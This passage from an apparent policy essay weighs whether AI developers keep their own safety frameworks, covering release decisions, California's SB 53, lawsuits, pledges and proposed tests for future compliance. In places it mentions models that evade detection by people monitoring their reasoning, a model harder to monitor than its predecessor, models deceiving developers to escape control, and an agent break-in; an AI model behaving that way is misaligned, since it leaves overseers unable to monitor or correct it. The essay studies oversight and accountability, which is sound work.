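| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor alignment results, and the risk to OpenAI's business | Moderate, because OpenAI had just released other models | 0.75 |

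A lack of testing capacity explains only some of these release decisions. OpenAI had no good test for long-range autonomy in February, and in July it lacked a secure enough place to test its agents. But Google could run evaluations, and xAI had already measured the lying rate that its rule prohibited.

The ratios for the three breaches multiply to 3.9 (1.5 × 1.3 × 2), and the two cases of restraint reduce that to about 1.9. This is probably still too high, because the Midas Project was searching for breaches. Developers released dozens of models in 2025 and 2026, and anyone who examined them all would probably find a few bad decisions even if the industry were improving. If the combined ratio for the three breaches is 2 instead of 3.9, the total falls to about 1, which favours neither reading.

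The cases don't fit the cost-dependent reading neatly either. xAI published its framework late and ignored a limit it could have amended at almost no cost. OpenAI accepted a delay that probably cost it far more than clarifying one clause in February would have.

Public attention may explain the difference better. In the inequality, a high chance of detection (q) can make even a burdensome rule worth following. Few people outside the field were following the wording of OpenAI's framework in February. By August, journalists, legislators and the White House were watching how OpenAI handled Astra. The framework was the same both times, so its text alone can't explain the change. OpenAI's staff may also have learned from the break-in, and six months of one company's behaviour isn't enough evidence to separate the effect of that lesson from the effect of public pressure.

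Two acts of restraint are also too few to show how reliable OpenAI is. If its decisions were independent, a company that kept only half of its expensive promises would still keep two in a row a quarter of the time. OpenAI's two decisions weren't independent, so they are even weaker evidence. Anthropic's pause on general releases might eventually add a case from another leading developer, but it had lasted less than a week by 5 December.

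None of these decisions required a developer to hold back a finished, well-behaved and profitable model for many months while a rival sold something similar. The argument from incentives predicts most confidently that a company in that situation would release the model, and a decision to hold it back would most strengthen the growing-pains reading. The cases so far show that a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay of weeks after a public accident. They give little basis for predicting whether it would accept a much longer delay when nobody had been hurt.

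## Separating voluntary improvement from the effect of law

When OpenAI delayed Astra in August 2026, California's SB 53 had been in force for seven months. The law requires large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. A company that keeps a promise in 2026 may have become more reliable, or may just want to avoid breaking the law. The same conduct in 2024 would have been much better evidence that voluntary practice works.

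The date SB 53 took effect doesn't clearly separate voluntary improvements from those caused by the law. Legislators introduced the bill in January 2025 and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September, so companies had time to prepare. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, so developers could already see that regulation might come. SB 53 didn't cause Anthropic and OpenAI to publish their frameworks in 2023, and the legislature acknowledged in the text of the law that major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice". It is much harder to tell what caused later improvements.

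### What the laws require

SB 53 applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), each must publish a framework and comply with it. With every new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must report certain serious incidents to the state within 15 days and may not mislead the public about whether it follows its framework.

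The law lets each company set its own thresholds and safeguards, and change them if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. A company can therefore still legally repeal one of its own rules before the rule applies.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The state's new oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law and was still hiring for it (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident. Penalties will reach $1 million for a first violation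 and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

Companies can choose whether to sign the European Union's Code of Practice, but the AI Act behind it is binding. The Code's first commitment, quoted in METR (2025), is to adopt a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework" that goes beyond best practice. Tech Jack Solutions, which publishes guidance for compliance teams, says enforcement for the most capable models begins on 2 August 2026. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

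### What a fine of $1 million can change

SB 53 caps the penalty, which belongs in F in the inequality C < R + qF, at $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion in late November 2026, or roughly $960 million a week. If delaying a model costs a tenth of one week's revenue, C is about $96 million. Even if the state were certain to detect the breach and win, the fine would equal only about 1% of C, and reputation would have to make up the other $95 million.

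Lawmakers cut the cap from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, though even $10 million would have covered only about a tenth of the cost of this delay. Violations may well also go undetected. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

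The fine can still matter for cheap duties. Suppose adding a table of risk ratings to a safety report costs $50,000 in staff time. With a $1 million fine, adding the table is worthwhile if the chance of detection is above 5%, even if the company doesn't care about its reputation.

Before SB 53, better performance by companies on duties that cost them little was evidence against the claim that self-regulation is systematically unreliable. For duties the law covers, it is now much weaker evidence, because people who blame incentives for the unreliability also expect companies to obey when obeying costs less than the likely fine.

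Defenders of SB 53 see it mainly as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which companies design their own risk management and government bodies have the power to check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues concede that California still needs stronger ways to check them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right start for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

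### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. It is separate from the Preparedness Framework. The new framework covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It sorts risks into tiers 1 to 3.

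In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing three models without assigning them tiers: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It also said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and the newer document explained how its practices met particular legal requirements.

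OpenAI has a better defence for some categories than for others. It promised to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". It defined no tiers for manipulation, so a missing rating there is hardly a breach. For cyberattacks, the definition of Tier 3 matches the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework almost word for word, and OpenAI did rate Astra Critical.

Loss of control is the hardest category for OpenAI to defend, because the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent category. One sign of Tier 2 is that a model can reliably evade detection, including by people monitoring its written reasoning. OpenAI had found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, so readers of the safety report would reasonably want to know whether OpenAI thought Astra had reached Tier 2.

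OpenAI also wrote that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting the remaining risk. If it did so for loss of control, SB 53 arguably required it to summarise that review, and if it didn't, it may not have followed its framework. OpenAI could answer that it called most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", and that it published its test results without turning them into a rating. Only the attorney general can sue to enforce SB 53.

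The omission could be an early fault of a new law. The framework was about a month old when the first of these models came out, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that there is no agreed way to evaluate loss of control. But assigning a provisional tier would have taken very little work, especially as OpenAI attached no specific safeguards to each tier. OpenAI also knew that outsiders were comparing its safety reports with its promises, because the Midas Project had accused it in February of breaking the same law with GPT-5.3-Codex, as Fortune reported.

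The episode favours the view that self-regulation is systematically unreliable over the view that it is still maturing, but only by perhaps 1.3 to 1, because OpenAI's wording gives the company so much latitude. A better test is whether OpenAI assigned tiers to the models it released after the September complaint.

### Anthropic's thinner legal framework

Gallagher reports that Anthropic also keeps two documents, its existing Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework published just before SB 53 took effect. The framework defines risk tiers but, in her account, attaches no binding safeguards to them. She calls it significantly thinner than the policy and suspects Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass.

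Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its legal framework under SB 53, but this made little difference when it dropped its pause commitment in February. If the policy had been the legal framework, SB 53 would have required only a new text and a published justification, and Anthropic supplied both anyway.

The separation could matter more for the remaining promises. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers caused the company mainly embarrassment, but it might have violated SB 53 if Anthropic's legal framework had included its ASL-3 protections.

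A company has a respectable reason to commit to little in a legal document. If missing a target is illegal, a sensible lawyer will advise the company to set targets it is sure to meet. A separate voluntary policy lets staff aim higher and admit failures. Anthropic, for example, might have said less about the classifiers if the admission could have led to a fine. But this reasoning also implies that a company will promise less once its promises can be enforced.

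OpenAI has made a similar division, describing its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law. Its Frontier Governance Framework forbids releasing a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but does not explicitly require OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model. If a court accepts the division, SB 53 does not cover OpenAI's most demanding promise.

Companies are somewhat more likely to use two documents in this way if they are acting on incentives than if they are inexperienced, by about 1.5 to 1. The two companies should count as one observation because both were responding to the same law and probably got similar legal advice.

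### The California lawsuit and the federal inquiry

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and made deceptive promises about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes and make it give up any profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has identified. It also pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. Bonta's claims were still allegations on 5 December, less than three weeks after he sued.

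Claims of nuisance and deception do not depend on SB 53, so its $1 million cap does not limit them. If complying meant accepting the $96 million delay, a company that ignored its reputation and had a 50% chance of being caught would comply only if the penalty exceeded $192 million. An order to give up profits could reach that amount.

The suit adds little to the evidence about OpenAI's conduct, because most of it concerns an incident already in the record, but the documents that emerge could add more. If they show that managers knew the test environment was unsafe and went ahead to save time, they would provide a strong example for the argument from incentives. Inexperience would be the better explanation if they show that engineers had good reason to trust the environment.

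The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is also investigating. Its inquiry became public one day after technology leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House, according to Ruberry (2026) in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. On 14 October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards and marketing. The FTC also planned to question executives. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, and in mid-October the FTC was still gathering documents.

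The inquiry matters mainly because it could attach a penalty to voluntary promises. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the FTC can act against a misleading claim without any law about AI. A company that tells customers its agents run in isolated environments may have to show that it had good grounds for saying so. That gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make vaguer ones. The FTC also plans to ask METR for information, which could make developers more wary of giving outside evaluators access.

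In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen a law the company had opposed. OpenAI may have learned from the break-in, may want its competitors to face the same restrictions, or may have hoped to soften the legal response. Any of these would explain the request, so it does little to show whether self-regulation is systematically unreliable or still maturing.

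### A comparison that could separate the causes

To estimate SB 53's effect, an observer could compare how often duties are met when the law covers them and when it doesn't, at companies inside and outside its scope, before and after January 2026. For example, the law covers summarising risk assessments at release but not paying outsiders who find jailbreaks. The invented figures below give the share of duties that companies met.

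| Companies and duties | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered companies, covered duties | 50% | 80% | +30 |
| Covered companies, other duties | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| Exempt companies, covered duties | 30% | 45% | +15 |
| Exempt companies, other duties | 30% | 35% | +5 |

Covered companies improved by 20 points more on the duties in the law than on other duties (30 − 10). Exempt companies also improved more on the duties in the law, by 10 points (15 − 5), perhaps because they could copy published examples. Subtracting the exempt companies' difference from the covered companies' difference leaves 10 points as the estimated effect of the law. The other 20 of the 30 points that covered companies gained on those duties would have had other causes, possibly including the learning that the growing-pains reading predicts.

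The method works only if, without the law, the gap in performance between the two kinds of duty would have changed in the same way in both groups of companies. It also requires that companies can't influence which duties are on the list. SB 53 makes a company's own framework binding, so the company partly decides which duties the law covers and will tend to choose those it expects to meet. An observer should therefore take the list from the statute and from promises companies published before Newsom signed the bill.

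Exempt companies are an imperfect comparison too, because a small European developer may fall below California's revenue threshold and still have duties under the AI Act. The sample is also small. King and Lenox could compare thousands of chemical facilities, but probably no more than a dozen AI developers meet both of SB 53's tests.

The Hugging Face break-in also complicates the picture, because it put pressure on every leading developer from July 2026. The first half of that year is more useful for judging the law's effect, since SB 53 was in force and the break-in had not yet happened. The disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think both date from that period, so the law did not end arguments about whether companies follow their rules, though it may have prevented other breaches that nobody heard about.

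Much of the data that would help separate voluntary improvement from the effect of law is confidential. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, along with the regular summaries large developers send California on the risks from models they use internally. From January 2027 the state must publish yearly reports on incidents, but only with anonymous, combined figures, so readers won't be able to match an incident to a company's promises. The first report will also have no earlier year for comparison, because developers had no duty to report incidents to California in 2025.

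The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage, though it covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control. The Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified, so a low count in the first report would not show that developers had kept their agents under control.

SB 53 is least likely to explain a company's most expensive decisions, because avoiding a $1 million fine wouldn't justify giving up far more than that. Anthropic's pause on general releases, for example, went beyond anything SB 53 required. But Anthropic announced the pause six weeks after receiving a federal subpoena and two weeks after California sued its main rival, so the threat of much larger penalties may have contributed to the decision.

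## Observations that would settle the dispute

After the event, someone who thinks self-regulation is maturing can attribute Anthropic's pause to restraint, and someone who blames incentives can attribute it to fear of the courts. The two sides would learn more from future events if they agreed beforehand on what result would count, by what date, and how likely that result is under each view.

The two sides would also need to estimate in advance how much a promise will cost the company, and agree on which outcomes don't count as a test. For example, if no model reaches a threshold by the deadline, the result supports neither side.

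The table lists five tests. The percentages are rough estimates of how likely each result is under each reading, assuming the occasion for the test arises. People on either side who want to change the estimates should do so before the results come in.

| Result to look for | Deadline | Systematic unreliability | Growing pains | Cost-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company holds back a finished flagship for 90 days, because its safeguards aren't ready, while a rival sells an equal one | End of 2028 | 5% | 25% | 5% |
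| A model reaches a threshold with demanding duties, and the company follows a rule it hasn't loosened in the past year | End of 2028 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| A company avoids repeating a cheap, exposed lapse in its next two major releases | End of 2027 | 35% | 80% | 80% |
| Scores on the 2025 White House rubric rise by 10 points on both cheap and demanding indicators | Early 2027 | 10% | 45% | 10% |
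| Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on time and meets its demanding Roadmap goals as first written | End of 2027 | 15% | 50% | 20% |

### A finished model that stays on the shelf

A model should count as finished once outside evaluators have the version the company plans to sell and the company has told someone, such as a government or its investors, when it plans to launch. The rival's model should score at least as well on independent benchmarks and be available for ordinary customers to buy. The company also shouldn't have had a public accident in the previous six months, since an accident gives it other reasons to wait. Ninety days is longer than either of OpenAI's decisions about Astra made customers wait.

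A delay like this would favour the growing-pains explanation over both alternatives by 5 to 1 (25% ÷ 5%). An ordinary launch would favour the alternatives by only about 1.3 to 1 (95% ÷ 75%), because even an optimist expects most companies to launch. A launch would therefore be weak evidence that incentives are to blame, unless the company's own rule clearly required it to wait.

Anthropic's pause will reach 90 days on 28 February 2027. It could qualify if Anthropic is by then withholding a finished model that is no better than one a rival sells. Even then, a ratio of 2 would be fairer than 5, because Anthropic is under legal pressure and can end the pause without breaking a rule. The end of the pause will be public, but only Anthropic and its outside evaluators can say when the model was ready.

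### A rule that survives until it applies

Anyone can run the test on rule changes by saving copies of the frameworks now. When a company announces that a model has reached a threshold, an observer can compare the text in force that day with the text from a year earlier. Clarifications and stricter wording are fine, but the company fails if the new text permits something the old one forbade, or if the company keeps the text and ignores it. A Critical rating from OpenAI for biological risk or self-improvement would be a good time to run the test, because OpenAI's framework calls for halting development at that level.

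A company could avoid the test by never announcing that it had reached the threshold. The test should therefore also begin if an outside evaluator with internal access thinks a model has probably crossed it. That condition would not have been met for Anthropic's AI research threshold in July 2026, when most of the relevant METR researchers leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

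### Lapses that outsiders have already exposed

Several companies will soon have a chance to repeat a lapse that would cost them little to avoid:

- Google can publish new risk evaluations on the day it next makes Deep Think much more capable.
- OpenAI can assign its own risk tiers to each flagship.
- xAI can publish its test results with each model and respect its limit on lying without inventing another exemption.
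- Mistral and Z.ai can publish the frameworks they promised at Seoul.

Outsiders can check all of this from public documents. If a company fixes its lapse, the evidence favors both growing pains and the cost-dependent reading over systematic unreliability by about 2.3 to 1, because a fix has an 80% chance under either of them and a 35% chance under systematic unreliability. If the company repeats the lapse, the evidence favors systematic unreliability over either of the other two by about 3.3 to 1 (65% versus 20%).

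Only a lapse that is expensive to fix can show whether companies are still learning to regulate themselves or whether their compliance depends on what it costs. The absence of human trials on flagship models is a good candidate. If researchers develop a three-week trial and companies still don't run it, the companies can no longer object that the model will be out of date before the trial ends.

### Scoring the White House pledges again

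Wang and colleagues scored the White House pledges using documents up to the end of 2024. From January 2027, any research team could apply the same 30 indicators to the same 16 companies using documents up to the end of 2026. The team should rescore the old documents at the same time, preferably with the dates hidden from the scorers, to show whether it is more generous or stricter than the original team.

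Before starting, the team should set aside the indicators that SB 53 now covers and sort the rest by how hard they are for companies to meet. If scores rise only on the easier indicators, that would support the view that companies' compliance depends on how hard it is. If scores don't rise in either group, that would suggest self-regulation is systematically unreliable.

A company might object that the pledges were made under a previous administration and that state laws have since replaced them. That would be a fair objection to treating a low score as a broken promise. But if a company stopped testing for a danger when that administration left office, this would suggest that it had been testing at least partly for political reasons.

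### Anthropic's reports and goals

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, its regular public account of the dangers of its models, in August 2026. Its policy allows at most six months between reports, so the next is due by February 2027. That report should reveal more than the first two, because Anthropic has since declared its AI research threshold met. It could also be the first for which the policy requires outside review, unless Anthropic argues that no current model has crossed the threshold. An outside evaluator would have to judge whether that argument was reasonable.

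An observer should save the current version of the Roadmap, Anthropic's list of safety goals, and grade it later. A goal counts as met only if Anthropic achieves it as originally worded and by the original date, so a goal that Anthropic postpones or softens is a miss. Observers can check the wording themselves, but they would need an auditor to confirm whether Anthropic met some of the security goals.

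If compliance depends on cost, the reports will arrive on time and Anthropic will meet the goals that consist of writing or launching something, but expensive security goals will fall behind schedule. If the problems so far are growing pains, Anthropic will meet the expensive goals too. Observers should also check that each new set of goals is no easier than the last.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

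On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, one of two joint pledges companies made that autumn. Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* quotes its four layers. Each company must monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team must make sure that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator must assess the same controls, and an independent board committee must oversee all of this.

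Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing the accord. That is useful here because if companies keep a promise that carries no penalty of its own, we learn more about voluntary practice than we do when they obey SB 53. However, the Federal Trade Commission could still pursue a company that misled customers about its audits.

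A year is long enough to hire an auditor, so by 29 September 2027 each company should have named its auditor and its committee. The auditor should also have confirmed publicly that it tested the controls on at least one flagship and that the company fixed the faults identified in testing. Most companies will probably manage this whichever reading of the record is correct, so failure would be more informative than success.

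The harder test would come if an auditor found a serious fault a week before a launch. The accord requires companies to resolve issues promptly, which could mean before the launch or soon after it. Ee and O'Brien noticed the same gap in the 2023 pledges. A company that postponed the launch would be following the stricter reading, which would support the view that self-regulation is still maturing.

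Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies, but not Google, Meta or xAI. Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, and to put in place ways of shutting the models down, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text sets no deadlines, and the French group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

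The shutdown promise is the easiest to check. Within a year, a company could stop a large group of its own agents in front of an outside observer and publish how long it took. Developers benefit from being able to stop their own agents, so cost would not easily explain a refusal. The evaluation promise needs a stricter definition than the signatories gave it. A reasonable definition is that a company breaks the promise if it releases a flagship model that no outsider has evaluated and does not publish a reason.

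Mistral deserves particular attention because it signed both the Seoul commitments and the Paris text, which cites them as groundwork. If it still has no framework by November 2027, it will have repeated an easily avoided lapse after signing the second pledge.

### Limits that every company shares

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a 30 November essay signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argues for limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on the limits, and each would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models exceeded any of them.

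OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options for the next piece of text. Better models have lower scores, so a limit would be a score that companies agree not to go below. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

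Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, from which perplexity is calculated, and offered to work on shared measures. But he thinks loss has drawbacks as a limit, because it reflects only the first stage of training and misses reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. Companies could also game the measure, or respect the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning, so their models could become more dangerous without crossing it.

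These are still proposals, so nobody can break them yet. A fair first test is whether OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted the same numerical limit, the same standard for safeguards and an outside checker by 30 November 2027. The limit should be one that at least one of them expects to reach within a year, since otherwise the promise would not constrain them.

A working limit would also test the incentive theory directly, because it would remove the penalty for acting alone. Suppose a pause costs a company 100, of which 80 is business lost to rivals and 20 is income that is only delayed. If reputation and the risk of punishment (R + qF) are worth 60, the company won't pause alone. If every rival stops at the same point, the cost falls to 20 and the company pauses, even though its staff and methods haven't changed.

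If incentives cause the shortfalls, companies that broke promises they made alone should keep a limit they share with rivals. If inexperience causes them, sharing the limit should make much less difference, because a company that can't measure a danger doesn't learn how when its rivals sign the same document. If companies did keep a shared limit, that would support the incentive theory's explanation of the shortfalls but undermine its forecast that self-regulation will remain unreliable, at least for promises that everyone makes together.

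The penalty of losing customers to rivals disappears only if everyone near the frontier joins and the checks are believable. If one holdout could capture half of the business at stake, pausing would cost 20 + 40 = 60, and the company would no longer have a reason to stop. If companies broke a limit despite full membership and good checks, losing customers to rivals could not explain it. If several leading developers refused to sign even under those conditions, Karnofsky would look right that many of them don't want to slow down on any terms.

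### How little a few expensive tests can prove

Suppose observers record five decisions in which keeping a promise was expensive, and the companies keep all five. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of five successes in a row is (1 − p)⁵. The highest failure rate that observers can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

Companies that break 45% of the promises that are expensive to keep would still pass five tests in a row one time in twenty, so five passes leave a rate that high plausible. Twenty passes in a row would lower the highest plausible rate to about 14%, and getting it below 5% would take 59. If five leading developers each face such a test once every two years, even 20 tests would take eight years.

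The calculation assumes that every test has the same chance of failure and that no outcome affects another. Real decisions meet neither condition, as OpenAI's two linked decisions about Astra showed. If 20 decisions came in five clusters, and all the decisions in a cluster turned out the same way for the same reason, they would provide about as much evidence as five independent decisions, and the limit would be back at 45%.

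Five successes could still be strong evidence for one reading over the other. If systematic unreliability implies a 60% failure rate on expensive promises and growing pains implies 30%, the chance of five independent successes is about 1% on the first reading (0.4⁵) and 17% on the second (0.7⁵). That favours growing pains by about 16 to 1. A government could reasonably conclude that companies were improving without knowing whether they fail 5% or 40% of the time.

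### What auditors would need to see

Published documents are enough to judge whether companies meet most undemanding duties. Judging the demanding ones requires someone who has access to the company and is free to publish what they find. METR had extensive access when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and it could publish its broad conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. But readers couldn't check the reasoning, and METR thought much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations.

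To learn why companies keep or break promises, an auditor also needs other material, starting with launch plans and sales forecasts written before the decision. Companies often say they made a sacrifice. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic sometimes makes a sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to do the right thing. Those forecasts would show which of these happened in each case.

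Auditors would also need access to internal warnings. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in and that these went unheeded. With the full exchange, an auditor could tell whether managers misunderstood a risk or accepted it to save time. Dated drafts of rule changes would show whether someone proposed loosening a rule before or after test results came in. The auditor should choose which duties to examine and see every test the company ran, including unpublished ones.

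Little of this requires publishing secrets. A finding such as "the company finished the required test nine days after launch" doesn't help anyone build a model. A company that wants to remove such a finding is probably protecting its reputation.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to go further than occasional audits by embedding evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They would verify safety practices and report incidents, and Amodei wants the law to require something similar. The plan becomes a useful test when an evaluator finds something embarrassing. If an evaluator has published such a finding by the end of 2027 without needing Anthropic's approval, Anthropic will have kept its promise despite the harm to its reputation.

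### Results that would favour the cost-dependent reading

Only a split result would favour the cost-dependent reading over both of its rivals. Suppose that by the end of 2028 companies have appointed their auditors, published reports on time and stopped repeating lapses that cost little to fix, all without a law requiring it, but have also loosened the next demanding rule before it applied and launched models despite bad audits. The good behaviour would be surprising if self-regulation were systematically unreliable, and the bad behaviour would be surprising if it were maturing. If this pattern is 10% likely on each of those readings and 50% likely on the cost-dependent one, someone who began with equal odds should then consider the cost-dependent reading about 71% likely (50 ÷ 70).

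The best way to settle this is to follow one duty as the burden of keeping it changes, because easy and burdensome duties may also differ in other ways, such as how new they are. For example, a company might wait 30 days between testing and release for three years, while no rival is close, then abandon the wait in the month a rival launches a better model. Inexperience couldn't explain the change, because the staff already knew how to wait. An inability to keep promises couldn't explain it either, because the company had kept this one for as long as it was easy to keep.
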